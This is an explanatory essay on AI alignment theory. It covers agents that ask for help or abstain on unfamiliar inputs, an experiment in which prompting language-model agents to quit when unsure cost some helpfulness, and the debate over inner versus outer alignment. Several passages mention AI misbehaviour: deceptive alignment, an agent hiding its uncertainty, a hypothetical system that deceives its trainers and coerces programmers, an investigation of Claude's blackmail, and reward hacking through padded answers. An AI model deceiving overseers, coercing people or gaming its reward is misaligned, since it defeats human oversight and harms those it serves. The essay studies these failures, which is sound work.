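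The original theorem applies only when an agent's actions do not affect the inputs it is compared on. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions can permanently change their environment. Such an agent also has to earn a high reward. Its total shortfall and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, so the average of each per step approaches zero.

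The agent must recognise unfamiliar inputs, and the theory reduces this to measuring a distance. Plaut and colleagues note that the agent does not need to know which features make similar inputs call for similar actions, as long as it can compute distances based on them. In practice, an out-of-distribution detector would have to supply those distances, and the detectors tried in CoinRun were too weak. If the braking predictor's distances ignored temperature, an icy road at 20 m/s would look identical to a dry one, and the agent would not ask for help.

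The mentor is another weak point, because a human helper can be absent, slow or, as in San Francisco's blackout, overloaded. Plaut and colleagues reply that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to use the system.

### Abstaining without help

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, ask what an agent can do without a mentor. The agent has a policy that works on familiar inputs, and at each step it can follow that policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

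Two assumptions make the problem tractable. The first is that one input is completely familiar and following the policy there earns a positive reward. The second is that the expected reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs, so the possible loss grows only gradually as inputs become less familiar.

The agent treats every input within about ln T of the familiar one as safe enough to try, a distance of 13.8 for a million steps. With L = 1, following the policy in this region loses at most about 14 points, apart from noise, which is bad but recoverable over a million steps. The agent divides the region into small cells, tries the policy in each, and stops using it in a cell once it finds that the policy does harm there. Outside the region, the agent always abstains.

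If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the agent's average shortfall per step approaches zero. Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution is necessary, because an agent that always tries the policy on its first input can have an infinite expected loss when very distant inputs are common enough. If every input is far from the familiar one, however, no agent can safely find out whether acting would be better than abstaining.

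These results concern the very long run. Even with one feature, L = 1, no noise, and constants left out, the main term of their bound takes about 25 million steps to fall below one point per step. The agent also has to know L beforehand, which is how quickly things can go wrong as inputs become less familiar. No error in their model is permanent in every sense, since a long enough run could make up for any fixed loss. Liaw and Plaut suggest studying "trap" states, from which an agent can never escape.

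Abstaining can cause harm in many real tasks, as it did when robotaxis stopped at San Francisco's intersections. Designers can choose another fallback, but they have to check that it is safe in the unfamiliar situations where the system will use it.

### Telling language models to quit

Abstention is easier to try with language models, because an agent can end its task. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The users' requests were well-meant but left out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

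The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with two others. The first told the agent that it could quit at any time, and the second that it must quit if it could not rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. A researcher who did not know the test wrote this stricter instruction, so it was not tailored to the tasks. Another language model simulated the tools and scored the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

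Permission to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17. The stricter instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. In the Bitcoin example, an agent with mere permission noticed the ambiguity but sent the money to the first address anyway, while one with the stricter instruction stopped and asked. The effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Safety, ordinary prompt | Safety, may quit | Safety, must quit if unsure | Tasks quit under the strict instruction |
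|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0% |

The models that responded most lost more helpfulness than the small average. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10, while GPT-4o's helpfulness fell by 0.31. Every task contained a hidden risk, so the experiment does not show how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon harmless work. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that quitting is a blunt response and that a better agent would often ask a clarifying question and continue.

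This method has no separate detector, so it relies on the model to identify when it lacks information. The stricter instruction seems to help mainly by making the model act on uncertainty it can already express. The method would not help with an error like noTC's forecast for Hurricane Lee, where nothing in the output indicated uncertainty.

A deceptive agent could also hide its uncertainty and choose not to quit. Plaut accepts this and says his approach is meant to shape agents during training rather than catch bad ones afterwards. An agent that is uncertain about what its designers want has a reason to ask, because the answer helps it do the right thing. The quitting experiment changed only the prompt, so it does not test whether training can produce such an agent.

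## Whether the failure is really separate from the loss

The working definition of outer alignment covers only the loss function. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, counted the training data as part of the objective too. His 2020 post *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* implies that Rule A fails on ice because the carmaker trained it for the wrong objective, low error on dry roads.

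The usual counterpart is inner alignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization* defined it only for mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal. Many researchers now apply the term to any system that learns the wrong thing from a correct training signal, and this looser usage caused part of the dispute.

### Wentworth's two cases

Wentworth starts from a definition by Evan Hubinger. A policy is optimal if it has the highest expected total reward, and an objective is outer-aligned if every optimal policy does what the designers want. Wentworth takes the expectation over the training distribution. Now suppose that training produces a policy that does harm in deployment:

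- If the policy is optimal on the training distribution, then an optimal policy is harmful, so the objective was not outer-aligned.
- If the policy is not optimal on the training distribution, the optimiser failed to find the best one.

With an outer-aligned objective, then, only imperfect optimisation can produce a harmful policy. Wentworth illustrates this with evolution. Birth control did not exist in our ancestors' environment, so wanting it did not reduce how many offspring they had. He calls its use today an outer alignment failure, because reproductive success in that environment is a different objective from reproductive success now. Masturbation was always possible and presumably wasted a little reproductive effort, so he attributes it to incomplete optimisation. He treats deceptive alignment the same way, blaming the objective if a deceptive model earns the maximum reward in training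 and the optimiser if it earns less.

The proof is valid, but it depends on what "objective" means. Wentworth uses it to mean the average training loss, Σ p(x)·ℓ(x), where p(x) is the share of the training data made up of input x. Under that definition, a lack of ice in the training data is a fault in the objective.

### The replies

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that no training environment is identical to deployment, so in practice every failure would count as an outer failure. Wentworth answered that the training setup, including the network's architecture, only has to cope with the shifts that matter.

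Ngo proposed a different test, which counts bad behaviour as an outer failure if it would have scored highly on the training reward or a natural extension of it. Wentworth replied that two cases still cover every failure, because either the behaviour scored highly on the reward function or training failed to optimise. But Rule A fits neither case, because its answer on ice would have a large squared error even though training optimised perfectly.

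Under Hubinger's definition, a loss is outer-aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect training and unlimited data, is aligned. "Unlimited data" includes everything the model meets in deployment, and Hubinger said he had never meant only the training distribution. No developer can meet these conditions, but assuming them removes generalisation from the definition. A deceptive model has to misbehave on some input and would lose reward there, so deception is never an outer alignment failure under this definition.

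Wentworth found a gap in Hubinger's definition. Two patients can have identical MRI scans when only one has cancer, so the best prediction depends on how often patients with that scan have cancer, which can differ between training and deployment. The car without a thermometer has the same problem. At 20 m/s, the answer with the lowest squared error is 30 metres if 1% of drives are icy and 114 metres if half are. The definition therefore needs a stated deployment distribution whenever the inputs do not determine the answer. With a thermometer, the share of icy drives does not matter, because Rule B is exact on every drive.

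Rohin Shah, who led the study of the agent that followed a bad partner, preferred to define outer alignment by the training distribution alone, because developers can check behaviour there. In his terms, a reward is outer-aligned if it encourages good behaviour in training, and a trained policy is inner-aligned, or robust, if it behaves well in deployment. Only behaviour in deployment matters in the end. However, suppose a reward function gives 100 points for walking into lava, but the training world has no lava. Shah's definition counts this reward as outer-aligned, although a robot that maximised it in a world with lava would walk into the lava.

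### Four verdicts on one car

Applied to Rule A, the definitions give these results:

| | Requirement for outer alignment | Verdict on Rule A |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Every rule that is optimal on the training data is safe in use | Outer failure |
| Hubinger | Every rule that is optimal on all data, including deployment, is safe | Outer-aligned, but fails to generalise |
| Ngo | The loss would not have rated the bad behaviour highly | Robustness problem, and not an alignment problem at all |
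| Shah | The loss encourages good behaviour in training | Outer-aligned, but an inner failure |

The remedies are the same under all four. The carmaker can add icy drives, choose a learning method that builds in the physics of friction, or have the car slow down below freezing. A heavier penalty on the dry drives would not help under any of them. To this extent the dispute is about names, and Wentworth came close to saying so. He later added a note that the others' definitions seemed to divide the problem reasonably, though he found the names misleading. He restated his own argument as:

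outer alignment + no generalisation error + full optimisation ⇒ alignment

He still held that mesa-optimisers are a problem in their own right only if they exploit flaws in the optimiser. Ngo complained that researchers had coined "inner alignment" for one especially worrying kind of generalisation failure. The formula sorts failures by cause, not by how much harm they do. Shah's agent did far more damage when it skilfully followed a bad partner than when it got stuck, though both were generalisation errors.

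Wentworth and another participant in the discussion differ on more than wording. Wentworth requires every optimal rule to be safe, while the other participant thought it more useful to ask whether at least one is. The braking predictor has a safe optimal rule, since Rule B also has zero loss, but the pneumonia networks probably don't. As long as the lungs alone don't settle the diagnosis, a network has to use the hospital as a clue to reach the lowest training loss. Even perfect optimisation with unlimited data from the same hospitals would then give a rule that misleads in Indiana, so "wrong objective" is a more natural description of that case. A better starting value for b would be enough to fix the braking predictor, but the pneumonia networks need different data or a different way of combining the losses.

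### Scores that training never gave

Hubinger's and Ngo's definitions both depend on how the loss would score inputs absent from training, and those scores cannot have affected the trained system. If b starts at 3/7, training on dry roads ends with Rule B even if the loss function would reward wrong answers on ice. A loss that is correct on ice is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the predictor to be correct there.

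Alex Turner makes a broader version of this argument in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (December 2022). He compares a loss function to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, although nobody wants that behaviour for its own sake. Turner also gives the human example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade. The soldier is not maximising his brain's reward signals, but past rewards helped form the values he acts on. Turner thinks the hard problem is predicting and controlling how a trained system generalises.

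This undermines the idea that developers must first write a perfect loss, but it supports the view that generalisation is a separate problem. The human example shows that good values can arise without a reward that describes them, but not how to produce them in a machine. Even if the carmaker trains with some other loss, it still needs a correct score to test the finished predictor on ice.

Sometimes nobody can say what the missing scores would have been. Shah described an AI system that writes changes to software and earns a reward when programmers accept them. In training, the programmers always judge correctly. After release, the system imprisons people and forces them to accept useless changes. Most of the ten or more alignment researchers he asked called this outer misalignment. When he added that the system had been deceiving its trainers all along, nearly all of them called it inner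 misalignment, although the second story only adds detail to the first. As with the code checker, the reward might have stood for the truth or for a person's verdict, an ambiguity that a measured stopping distance doesn't have.

*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* recommends deciding in advance which faults the reward function should prevent and which the training process should, so whether a failure counts as inner or outer depends on that choice. Ngo's later essay, *Outer vs inner misalignment*, tries to base the classification on causes by asking how much developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the failure. Relabelling the dry drives can't repair Rule A, because with b at zero, predicting 200 metres on ice requires a = 1/2, which also predicts 200 metres on a dry road. Inductive bias is therefore mainly responsible. Better labels would have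 changed what Epic's first sepsis model learned, so in that case the training signal was at fault. Ngo calls this classification rough, because the training signal and inductive bias both contribute to everything a system does.

Paul Christiano uses the two labels mostly for a two-step plan of developing a good objective and then building a system that adopts it. In an interview that Turner quotes, he says that in general nobody can look at a system and point to its outer and inner parts. Elsewhere he calls the labels useful for intuition but not clean enough to define research problems. If he had assumed that a good objective leads to correct generalisation, he might have overlooked how models generalise from questions people can check to questions they cannot. This is partly why he worked on the low-stakes setting instead. Anthropic also didn't use the labels when it investigated Claude's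 blackmail, and instead asked directly whether training had encouraged the behaviour or had generalised badly.

### Whether every catastrophe is a shift

Daniel Dewey proposed two problems in place of the labels. In "evaluation breakdown", people and reward functions can no longer detect harmful behaviour. In "high-level distribution shift", a model remains competent in a new kind of situation but does something its designers did not intend. He argued that when a model misbehaves in use, usually either it behaved the same way in training and nobody noticed the harm, or training included no sufficiently similar situation.

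A commenter asked whether this makes every catastrophe a distributional shift by definition, since none occurred in training. The commenter compared that reasoning to saying that humans are dangerous because they now live in different places from their ancestors. People did move, but their intelligence explains the danger better.

Under Dewey's division, a later catastrophe can happen without distributional shift if the model's behaviour was harmful in training and nobody recognised it. He also allowed that less standard training methods could produce failures of neither kind. Another possible cause is chance, because a rare random failure may not occur in training.

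The commenter is right, however, that the word "shift" explains little by itself. Training and deployment always differ in some way, so a useful explanation has to identify which difference caused the failure. Sun and colleagues did this for the weather model by removing strong cyclones from its training data in a controlled experiment.

### When the best prediction is unsafe

A predictor with the lowest possible loss on every input can be dangerous to use. Suppose that stops from 20 m/s on a dry road take between 25 and 33 metres, with every distance in that range equally likely. A prediction of 29 metres minimises the expected squared error, but a car that leaves exactly 29 metres will hit the obstacle in half of its stops. If the loss instead penalises each metre of underestimate a hundred times as heavily as each metre of overestimate, the best prediction is almost 33 metres. More dry-road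 data would not correct the 29-metre answer, so this failure comes from the choice of loss.

In theory, a perfect predictor would consider every program that could have produced its data, giving simpler programs more weight. Some theorists worry that a few of those programs would contain agents who shape the predictions for their own purposes. Hubinger agreed that harm of this kind would be an outer failure, because the predictor would have reached the optimum of its loss. Prediction losses are therefore not outer-aligned by default, and someone has to argue that their optimum is safe. Hubinger has since become less worried about pretraining in practice. In a 2025 essay, he put the risk of catastrophic misalignment from scaling up pretraining alone at 1–5%, down from 5–10% two years earlier. Large models trained this way have so far remained predictors rather than becoming agents.

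### Where a different loss does help

Group DRO beat equal sampling on one task by combining the losses differently. Results like this seem to contradict the claim that a better loss cannot repair behaviour on new inputs, but Group DRO cannot protect a group that has no training examples.

The failure is harder to separate from the loss when the loss is logarithmic. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that under certain conditions logarithmic loss keeps an imitator's errors from growing with the length of the task. The loss reduces the shift because a policy that copies whole runs faithfully seldom reaches a situation the expert did not. The proof does not guarantee what the policy will do if it does reach one.

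The loss and the shift are hardest to separate when the reward is learned. A preference model learns from comparisons between an early assistant's answers, then has to score new answers as training keeps changing the assistant. Zhao therefore describes reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores without doing what people want, as a form of distributional shift. Suppose people compared answers of 100 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one because it was more complete. A preference model might learn to give one point per hundred words, and the assistant could then earn 20 points with 2,000 words of padding.

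*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a preference model trained only on the early answers gives inconsistent estimates for the updated assistant, so even unlimited data of the old kind would not correct them. The remedy is to retrain the preference model every few updates, giving more weight to comparisons that resemble the assistant's current answers. This improved results on summarisation and chat, but reweighting cannot make up for a style of answer that is missing from the comparisons. By Hubinger's definition, the assistant's failure here is an outer one, caused by its preference model's failure to generalise.

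### The claim that survives

A narrow claim holds despite all of these objections. If two rules give the same answers on every training input but different answers on some kind of input that training lacks, any loss calculated from the training answers scores both rules the same, however it weights or combines those answers. Which rule the system learns then depends on its inductive bias.

Wentworth and Hubinger could both accept this, because it does not depend on what "objective" means. It also does not assume that the loss is correct on the missing inputs. If the loss is correct there, developers can fix the failure by collecting the missing examples and training on them. Otherwise, as with Epic's first model, training on new examples will teach the model the wrong answers.

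Even if the claim is right, changing the loss can change how a system behaves on new inputs. Most parameters in a large network affect its answers to many kinds of input, so a different loss may lead training to a different one of the tied rules. We cannot tell from the training scores whether that rule is any better on ice. When a kind of input is rare in the training data rather than absent, the loss and the way training combines it across examples can determine whether the system learns from the few examples it has.
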